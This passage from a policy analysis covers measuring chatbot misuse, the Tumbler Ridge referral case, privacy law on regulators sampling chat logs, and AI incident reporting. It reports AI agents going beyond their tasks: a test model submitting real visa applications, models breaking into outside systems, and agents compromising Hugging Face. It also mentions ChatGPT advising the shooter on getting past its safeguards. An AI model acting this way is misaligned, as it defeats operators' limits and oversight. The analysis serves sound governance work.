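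The 0.05% hit rate includes any real attempts to get help with a weapon, but it still gives a sense of scale. If the hypothetical provider flagged 0.05% of its conversations, it would get 50,000 flags a week. With 1,000 real cases among its conversations, its precision would be at most 2%, even if it caught every one.

Some companies also count the accounts they ban. Anthropic publishes this number along with the number of appeals and the number of accounts restored. Successful appeals reveal some false positives, but many wrongly banned users will open another account or go to a competitor instead of appealing. People banned for good reason can do the same, so a ban is weak evidence that misuse has stopped.

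### Detections sent to an outside body

US federal law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they detect to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that forwards reports to the police. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material, so those that search harder report more.

NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop occurred because NCMEC had begun to let companies bundle related reports about the same viral content. The 2024 reports covered about 29 million separate incidents.

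The number of reports from AI companies is growing fast. OpenAI sent NCMEC about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024. ChatGPT also gained users over that period, and OpenAI expanded its capacity to review reports, so the increase doesn't show how much abuse grew. In all of 2025, NCMEC received more than a million reports connected with AI. Most came from Amazon, which had found the material in data it collected to train models, so a regulator who used the total to measure chatbot misuse would have been badly misled. NCMEC could do little with Amazon's reports because the company did not say where the material came from.

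The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because many lacked basic information. Some left out whether a person at the company had looked at the file. If nobody had, American police often needed a warrant to open it. This suggests that a duty to report needs to specify what a report must contain as well as when to send one.

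### The referral threshold and Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI set its own rule on when to tell the police about planned violence. That rule came under scrutiny after an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five students at the local secondary school, and then herself on 10 February 2026.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. Its automated systems had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", and staff had reviewed it. According to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. The Republic reported that this threshold was an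 imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account only after her name became public.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had loosened its referral criteria some months earlier. Reviewers now recognize that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time in the chat. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

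The June 2025 case would have looked like a success in a statistical return, which would have shown a correct flag, a completed review and a ban. The original decision depended on the rule that staff applied after the classifier flagged the account, so better recall would not have changed it.

A looser rule for referring people to the police also has drawbacks. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people whose accounts a provider bans for violent content would go on to attack someone. If the provider referred all of them, then for every future attacker, the police would also receive details of the private conversations of 9,999 people who would not attack anyone. Officers would face the same base-rate problem as the provider, with more serious consequences for anyone wrongly suspected.

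British Columbia's government tried to find out what had happened but could not get the records. When the province sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, its attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The lawsuit alleges, in a claim no court has tested, that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that its leadership overruled them.

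The province's privacy commissioner, who is independent of the government, also asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June, and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), a report by The Canadian Press. The commissioner was still waiting for the documents more than eight months after the attack.

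The federal government's main response is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced in June 2026. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is immediately available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill would also make companies publish safety plans, with figures on flagged content and assessments of how well their measures work. The bill does not impose a general duty to report incidents.

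Canada's Bill C-34 leaves the referral threshold partly open. Chatbot services would have to be transparent about their thresholds for reporting a crisis (Government of Canada, 2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP (Government of Canada, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*). Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December, when MediaPolicy.ca expected changes to it (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

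British Columbia wants to go further, and its attorney general has asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), another Canadian Press report, quotes law professor Robert Diab, who thinks existing offences and the duties in Bill C-34 would be enough.

### Reporting the rules instead of the counts

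A regulator could have questioned OpenAI's threshold before the attack if it had known what the threshold was. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to collect such information. Developers would have to enter their most capable models in a national register before release, with a summary of how they monitor each model in use, and confirm or update their entries twice a year. The proposal aims to keep the burden small by asking mostly for information that companies already have.

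A useful summary would name the indicators a company watches, the level at which each triggers a response, and the response itself. For violence, the company might state that a classifier looks for discussion of attacks, that staff read every flagged conversation above a certain score, and that they call the police only if they find credible plans for an imminent attack. A government could start with these descriptions and add direct monitoring once officials knew which figures were worth requesting.

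This approach has almost no effect on users' privacy, since it requires no data about them. It would also have shown Canadian officials both OpenAI's original criteria and the later change. A public rule on when a company calls the police helps users understand the risk to their privacy. But some details, such as classifier thresholds, would have to stay confidential, because people could use a published threshold to stay just below it.

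However, a written rule doesn't show whether staff follow it. If British Columbia's allegation is true, the important fact was that reviewers and managers disagreed, which no description of the process would have revealed. A list of indicators also doesn't show how many cases the classifiers miss, so a regulator needs some numbers to check the rules against.

### Making a hit rate usable

Precision, measured by reading a random sample of flags, is the most useful number to add to a hit rate. The hypothetical provider might report 100 million conversations, 100,899 flags, and 89 confirmed cases in a random sample of 10,000 flags. Officials could then estimate that the classifier had caught about 900 cases and treat that as a minimum for the true amount of misuse, subject to sampling error and the reviewers' judgment.

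To estimate a total from the minimum, regulators need the classifier's recall, the share of actual cases it flags. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on cases the classifier missed. A provider can estimate it by reading unflagged conversations or by planting test cases. The provider should report its method and margin of error with the estimate, since a classifier that caught 90% of last year's attacks may catch a much smaller share of this year's.

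Officials also need the number of cases at each later step, with confirmed misuse separated from false alarms. If the provider blocked 600 of its 900 detected cases before the model answered and found the other 300 afterwards, the safeguards let through at least 300 harmful answers, plus any that the classifier missed. A total for "actions taken" would not show this. For referrals, the return should give the number of cases that reviewers recommended sending to the police and the number that the company sent. A regulator comparing the two would notice a dispute like the one alleged in British Columbia.

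Every figure needs a stated unit (messages, conversations or users), a definition of the harm, and the classifier version and threshold that produced it. When a provider changes any of these, it should run the old and new versions on the same week's traffic and report both results. Otherwise officials can't tell whether a jump in the figures came from a change in user behavior or in the way the provider counts.

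## Sampled conversations and privacy law

All of these figures depend on people reading conversations, and so far those people have worked for the provider. To check the figures, a regulator would need transcripts, the stored records of single conversations or agent runs. If the provider's staff reported 89 confirmed cases among 10,000 flags, officials could reread a few hundred of the same conversations and see whether they agreed.

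A transcript can also show how a safeguard failed. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If that is right, engineers repairing the safeguards would need that exchange more than any count of flags. The logs are becoming public only because victims' families and British Columbia sued. Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered their release on 3 December 2026, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which the parties may propose to keep under seal.

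Classifiers look only for harms that somebody has already named. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) calls this an "unknown unknown" problem. When children began eating laundry detergent pods, the videos were public on TikTok, so health officials could respond. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a chatbot recommending something equally strange in private. Nicholas also points to Google's decision to stop its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Without data on how people used Gemini for that purpose, nobody could tell whether the ban kept more voters from false information or from useful information.

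### How many conversations someone would have to read

If a share p of conversations are serious misuse, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the hypothetical provider, p is 0.00001, so a random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Officials would need a sample of about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

The table compares this with reading only conversations that the classifier flagged, or only those it did not flag. The figures are based on the classifier from the earlier example, which flagged 100,899 conversations, including 900 of the 1,000 cases, and on an assumed three minutes of reading per conversation.

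| Conversations read | Serious cases expected | Harmless conversations read per case | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 0.1 | 100,000 | 500 |
| 300,000 at random | 3 | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 flagged | 9 | 111 | 50 |
| 3 million unflagged | 3 | 1 million | 150,000 |

One official could read 1,000 flagged conversations in little more than a week. That sample would be enough to check roughly whether the provider's precision figure was accurate.

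Checking recall is far harder. The 100 missed cases are spread among nearly 100 million unflagged conversations, about one in a million. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, officials would need to read some 3 million conversations, which would take about 80 people a year. If they found exactly one, the week's total of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 185. With 900 detected cases, recall could therefore be anywhere from 83% to nearly 100%.

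Officials could find missed cases more easily by sampling conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 100 missed cases fell in a band of 1 million conversations. A random sample of 50,000 from that band would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. It would miss the other 40 cases, which the classifier scored as harmless and which might include the newest methods of attack. A different model could screen the unflagged traffic and refer suspicious conversations to human readers, though two models trained on similar examples may miss the same cases.

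Random samples work much better for finding common problems than rare ones. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has at least a 95% chance of including an example of any given type that makes up at least 1 in 3,300 of the total. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines in 1 conversation in 1,000, the sample would contain about ten examples.

### Ways to give access

The simplest arrangement for a regulator is a de-identified export, in which the provider removes names, addresses and account numbers from the sampled conversations and sends a copy. Officials can reread the text when new questions come up and run their own classifiers on it. But the provider no longer controls the copy, and a theft would expose every conversation in it.

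In a reading room, officials read conversations at the provider's premises or on a locked-down terminal, and they take away notes and counts but no transcripts. This works well for the 1,000 flagged conversations but poorly for large samples. The provider can also see which conversations interest the regulator, unless the rules forbid it to look.

An accredited third party, such as an audit firm, could read the sampled conversations and report its findings, so that no official would see users' words. Users may still object to strangers reading them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed in September 2026. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about privacy, alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. A legal duty to allow review would have to come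 with clear notice to users, or it would invite the same complaint.

A regulator could instead submit a query or a classifier, which the provider would run on the stored conversations, returning only the results. Nicholas describes a version called a data clean room, in which outsiders analyse data in a monitored environment without seeing the raw records. Anthropic's pilot with three research groups worked similarly, but the researchers could not check how the conversations had been sorted in response to their questions. Differential privacy can limit what the results reveal, and secure enclaves can restrict who sees the data while a query runs.

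Users can also donate their conversations. WildChat, the public collection that several of the studies above used, offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share what they wrote. According to Nicholas, WildChat found that one publicly available prompt for defeating the model's safeguards worked 70% of the time when people tried it. Consent removes most of the legal difficulty, but donors are not typical users, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to volunteer. Donations are therefore a reasonable source on medical questions or schoolwork but a poor one on serious misuse.

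Companies can also obstruct data donation. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission when it shut down a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political advertisements they saw. The commission replied that the agreement did not prohibit such sharing. Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data with users' permission.

### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

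The closest example of outsiders obtaining a large sample of transcripts comes from a copyright dispute. In 16 combined lawsuits, The New York Times, other news organizations and many authors are suing OpenAI over its use of their work (National Law Review, 2026). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how the chatbot used their articles.

OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million conversations, as Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* explains, but later offered only those that matched search terms linked to the publishers' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that offer, because conversations that did not reproduce an article could still bear on whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. On 7 November 2025 she ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample.

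The logs were a random sample of complete conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample left out business and education customers and everyone who used the models through the API. When the order was issued, the newest conversation was about a year old. A regulator with the same sample would have learned nothing about that year's models or how companies used them.

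OpenAI (2025) argued in a court filing that the scale of the disclosure was far out of proportion to the needs of the case and that the court had given too little weight to users' privacy. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Like Wang, he relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts how the parties may use evidence. Stein added that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose calls were secretly recorded.

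OpenAI gave its account of the result in October 2026. Its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to a brief summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If each came from a separate chat, that is about 1.2 per million, and a random sample of 10,000 chats would have had about a 1% chance of including one. So a huge random sample can measure a very rare event if software can recognize it. A program can compare a chatbot's answer with a newspaper article, but it has no such original to compare with a request for help with a weapon.

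The count comes from OpenAI's expert, and the publishers accuse OpenAI of withholding evidence. In July they asked the court to penalise the company, alleging that it had deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for the publishers' content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). As of early November, the court had not yet ruled on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

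The dispute is useful for interface design because Wang and Stein had to choose between having the company search the sample and giving access to all of it, and both chose full access. But they were supervising one lawsuit, with a defined question and lawyers on both sides. A standing interface would need a statute to set similar limits.

### How much removing names achieves

Critics attacked the second safeguard. A Techdirt article, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, argues that anyone can, with a little work, link much of almost any large "anonymized" dataset back to individuals. In 2006, for example, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing their names with numbers. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one user, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her searches.

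Language models have made it easier to re-identify people from anonymized text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, after removing identifying details. In a 2026 paper on re-identification, Tianshi Li used ordinary models with web search on 24 of the interviews, in which scientists discussed their work, and linked six to specific publications and so to their authors. Scientists are easier to trace than most people because they publish. But a long chat history covers more subjects than an interview, which may make the user easier to trace.

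Conversations also contain information about people who never used the chatbot. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in the WildChat dataset. For example, someone who pastes in a landlord's letter for translation also shares the landlord's name. Software can remove many such names, but the study also found mentions of sexual preferences and drug habits, which a filter for names and addresses would not remove.

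Removing names is therefore worth doing but is not enough on its own. In December 2025 Wang found that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users given both de-identification and the protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). That reasoning is sound when access is limited to a small group of lawyers who face penalties if they try to identify anyone, but it would not hold for a copy passed among several government departments.

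### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, including those by civil regulators. For decades it gave little protection to records held by companies. In 1970s cases about bank records and dialed telephone numbers, the Supreme Court developed the third-party doctrine, under which people who voluntarily gave information to a company lost their expectation of privacy in it.

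The Court limited this doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier, because the records are so revealing and nobody can take part in modern life without generating them.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court went further. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had a warrant for Google's data on every phone near a credit union. Google first gave them an hour of location data on 19 unnamed users. Officers then chose nine of them, received two hours of data on each, still without names, and asked Google to identify three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. On 29 June the Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three,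 though Justice Gorsuch, one of the six, did so on separate grounds.

Justice Kagan's majority opinion likens the location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The opinion does not mention chatbots, but a conversation with one resembles a private document more than it resembles a canceled check. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) conclude in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that the ruling undercuts the government's main argument for access to chat logs. The ACLU of Massachusetts expects the Court to extend protection to material in the cloud generally.

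*Chatrie* also casts doubt on the idea that removing names exempts a request from the Fourth Amendment. The court treated all three steps of the warrant as parts of one search process, and some of the location tracks without names led to private homes, a school and a hospital. The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made each step reasonable.

Other judges have taken a narrower view of privacy online. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, and Fallon contrasts that decision with *Chatrie*. In February 2026 a federal court held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a public AI platform (Jones Day, 2026). That ruling and Stein's both came before *Chatrie*,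 and neither decided whether the government needs a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that no federal court appeared to have settled that question for chat histories.

Legal protection for chats may depend on how people reach the model. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel discussion in which lawyers thought the Fourth Amendment should protect chats. But they warned that a court might see less privacy where a user relies on several layers of agents or plug-ins from other companies, since more companies can then see the data.

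Providers have rights of their own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that hotels must show police their guest registers on demand. Hotels still had to keep registers and the city could inspect them, but a hotel that refused had to have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before it was punished. The Court has allowed looser inspection rules for a few closely regulated industries, including firearms dealing and mining, but it declined to add hotels, and a court might well refuse to add AI.

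New York City passed an ordinance requiring home-rental websites to report details of every host and rental each month. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He found that the companies had their own privacy interest in their users' records, and that the city was demanding nearly all of them without suspicion or a chance for prior review. The city later settled for less data. A monthly demand for every AI conversation would face the same objection, but a demand for 1,000 flagged conversations would be far easier to defend if the provider could challenge it first.

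Sending the transcripts to a private reviewer would not avoid these limits. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC, the nominally private body that receives reports of child abuse material, was acting as part of the government or as its agent when it opened a user's email. A court may treat a firm the same way if a statute requires it to read conversations.

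### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when certain providers may disclose messages stored on their computers. To obtain them, the government needs a subpoena, a warrant or other legal process, depending on the kind of data. If the Act covers chatbot conversations, a regulator could not collect their contents under an ordinary reporting rule. Congress, rather than a state legislature, would have to write an exception.

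Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act covers conversations with hosted AI models and that the government needs a warrant to obtain them. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that pass between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated what people type into search engines as content. Federal agents seem to share Pfefferkorn's view, because they applied for a warrant under the Act when they sought a ChatGPT user's identity in 2025. Pfefferkorn concedes, however, that an agent may have copied the application's wording from an old template.

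In her ruling of 3 December, however, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed. Corley was deciding whether documents in a lawsuit should stay secret, so another court could reach a different conclusion after fuller argument. The panel that Perkins Coie describes thought the Act probably applies but accepted that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

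Donation is safe on either reading, because the Act lets a provider disclose a user's messages with that user's consent.

### European data protection law

In the European Union, a transcript is personal data if somebody could reasonably identify a person from it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company hand over such data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from a law that serves the public interest and is proportionate to its aim. Conversations about health, religion, politics or sex life need stronger justification and specific safeguards. Companies and authorities must also limit the data to what they need, so 1,000 flagged conversations are easier to justify than 300,000 random ones. Similar rules bind the EU's own institutions, including the AI Office.

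In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a European agency had sent a consulting firm comments from shareholders and creditors, with code numbers in place of names. The EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying the people behind it. But the body that collected the data must still inform those people of the recipient. Chat transcripts will often still be personal data for the recipient, because the text itself can reveal who wrote it.

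The same court has repeatedly ruled against making companies store everyone's data in case the authorities want it. It annulled the EU's Data Retention Directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) and rejected similar national laws in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016). In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed governments to order general retention of traffic and location data only during a genuine and serious threat to national security, for a limited time and under independent review. These rulings concerned who called whom, when and from where. The court has been stricter about content, saying in *Schrems* (2015) that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life.

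Most of these cases concerned telephone and internet companies, and chatbots may fall outside the telecoms rules, but the court's reasoning about fundamental rights would probably still apply. A law that made providers keep every conversation for a regulator would therefore be at serious risk of being ruled unlawful. A law that let the AI Office sample conversations that providers already keep for their own purposes would be more likely to be upheld.

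### Oversight or surveillance

Supporters of direct access point out that without it, only the companies can observe their own conduct. Nicholas warns that transparency reports can become marketing and that companies can leave out unflattering figures. Other regulators have dealt with similar problems. The US Food and Drug Administration makes drug companies share clinical-trial data with researchers without major risks to patients' privacy, and utilities have shared data on electricity use. Nicholas wants AI companies to test direct access, but for vetted researchers, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether existing techniques protect chat logs well enough.

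Civil-liberties groups worry about what happens once the channel exists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary, insists that access require a warrant, and predicts that without privacy people would avoid using chatbots to learn and seek help. There is some evidence of such an effect on Wikipedia. Jon Penney found in 2016 that views of its articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. Monitoring would do real harm if it made a chatbot user who is thinking about suicide stay silent for fear of officials.

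The history of location data supports the worry about growth. According to the opinion in *Chatrie*, Google received its first warrant for phones near a crime scene in 2016, then 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Google eventually moved the records onto users' own devices, where it could no longer search them. A similar search of ChatGPT has already happened. In the 2025 case, according to the Congressional Research Service, investigators knew their suspect only by an online username. But the suspect had told an undercover investigator about several exchanges with ChatGPT, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The warrant required OpenAI to disclose details of the user who had entered that prompt and received those responses. Pfefferkorn takes this as a sign that OpenAI could also list everyone who had typed a given prompt.

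Both sides have a good case, and they disagree less about reading 1,000 conversations than about where the text could go next. Supporters of oversight lose little by agreeing to keep the conversations from the police, and there is also a legal reason to do so. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and passed the results to the police. The scheme's immediate purpose was to gather evidence for law enforcement, although the hospital had said the tests served patients' health. A safety regulator whose samples regularly led to prosecutions could lose its authority in the same way.

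### A sample small enough to defend

For the hypothetical provider, the best use of reading time is a monthly random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations. A year of samples would contain about 107 real cases, enough to estimate precision to within about a fifth of its value. The readers would see 12,000 of 5.2 billion conversations, or about 1 in 430,000. They could work in a reading room, with names removed from the conversations, and compare their verdicts with those of the provider's staff.

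Once a year the regulator could add a random sample of 10,000 conversations to look for harms that no classifier covers. An automated tool could first sort these into groups, so that people read only the unfamiliar ones. The regulator could also have a second classifier run on the provider's servers to look for missed cases among millions of unflagged conversations, then read a small sample of what it picks out. The resulting estimate of recall, the share of actual cases that were flagged, would be rough, and officials should publish it with its margin of error.

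Before any conversations are sampled, a statute would have to give providers a way to challenge requests before a judge. It should also ensure that users are told officials may read a small number of conversations, and forbid attempts to identify those users. It should not require companies to store conversations longer than they otherwise would. If American courts decide that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, Congress would also have to permit these disclosures.

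The hardest rule to write is what someone reading the sampled conversations should do on finding a credible plan for an attack. Staying silent would be indefensible, but a general right to tell the police would turn the sample into the surveillance channel that critics fear. The reader could alert the provider, which still knows whose account it is and can apply its own rule on referrals to the police. The regulator would ask a judge for the user's name only if the provider failed to act on an imminent danger to life.

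## Incident reports

The evidence considered so far mostly describes what customers do with a model. Several of the most serious AI failures of 2026 happened during companies' own training runs and tests, so no sample of customer conversations would have included them. In these cases, agents entered computer systems without permission.

A regulator would normally learn of such an event from an incident report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop presentation, describes an incident report as a formal notification to a designated government body. The presentation separates these reports from information sharing, the ongoing exchange of safety lessons among developers, researchers and governments.

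### What an incident feed needs

Anthropic asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. An authority that wanted to hear about such cases would have to settle seven things:

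- a definition: does a form sent to the wrong website count as an incident?
- a threshold: how serious must an incident be before the company has to report it?
- a clock: how soon is the report due, and does the time run from the event or from its discovery?
- required fields: which facts must the report contain?
- preserved evidence: which logs must the company keep so that others can check its account?
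- a recipient: which office reads the report, and who tells the organization that the agent affected?
- a follow-up: who makes sure that the company fixes the cause?

The purpose of the feed affects all of these choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists policy goal, enforcement and reporter anonymity among the main features of a reporting system. An authority needs proof of fault to punish negligence, but to prevent a repeat it needs engineers to describe their mistakes freely, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment.

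### What the laws require

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behavior by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that older laws apply only in particular circumstances. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that sees alarming behavior from a model in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

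State and European laws go further. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, compare the main ones:

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
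| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The shorter American deadlines matter less than they seem to, because the definition excludes most incidents. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

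- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

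A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition.

The EU's definition is wider. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice also accept fixed deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved:

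| Consequence | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must then submit a final report within 60 days.

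The Code also calls for more information than California's SB 53. An SB 53 report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A report under the Code also covers the victims, the chain of events, the company's response, and a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed. The Code mentions near misses, but only as background to a serious incident.

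Some events still fit none of the categories. In September OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident where agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that this was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm, so it had no obvious reporting deadline.

### A definition based on control

In October 2026, three US agencies took a different approach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent does something significant without instructions and so breaches the limits its operator set on the task or weakens the measures that keep humans in charge.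 The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The visa applications fit this definition well. They would not count as a critical safety incident in California, and it is hard to see which of the harms the EU lists they caused.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* defines "near miss" differently. It defines incidents by their effects, so a near miss is any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. If an agent escaped its test environment and engineers stopped it before it touched anything outside, that would be a near miss by this definition but a full control incident under the federal guidance. An authority that combined reports written under both definitions would get meaningless totals.

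The guidance also excludes actions that an adversary directs. If an agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, the guidance treats the agent as instructed. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations would not count either, since no agent exceeded its operator's limits. An authority that adopted this definition would need a second category to cover human misuse.

Tests with real targets are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had asked for attacks, but not on those systems. The cases probably still count as control incidents, because the definition covers implicit limits and the guidance lists exploiting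 a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example.

Three of the guidance's ten practices cover notifying affected parties, the government and the public. Others cover keeping evidence and checking containment before agents resume work. Companies should also set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. The guidance leaves severity scores, which an authority would need to set a threshold, for future work.

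The White House has used firmer language without adding a legal duty. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, warned AI companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

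### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known control incident began in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Agents gained internet access, exploited vulnerabilities and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and accessed limited private data there. According to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026), OpenAI did not know about the incident until Hugging Face told the company.

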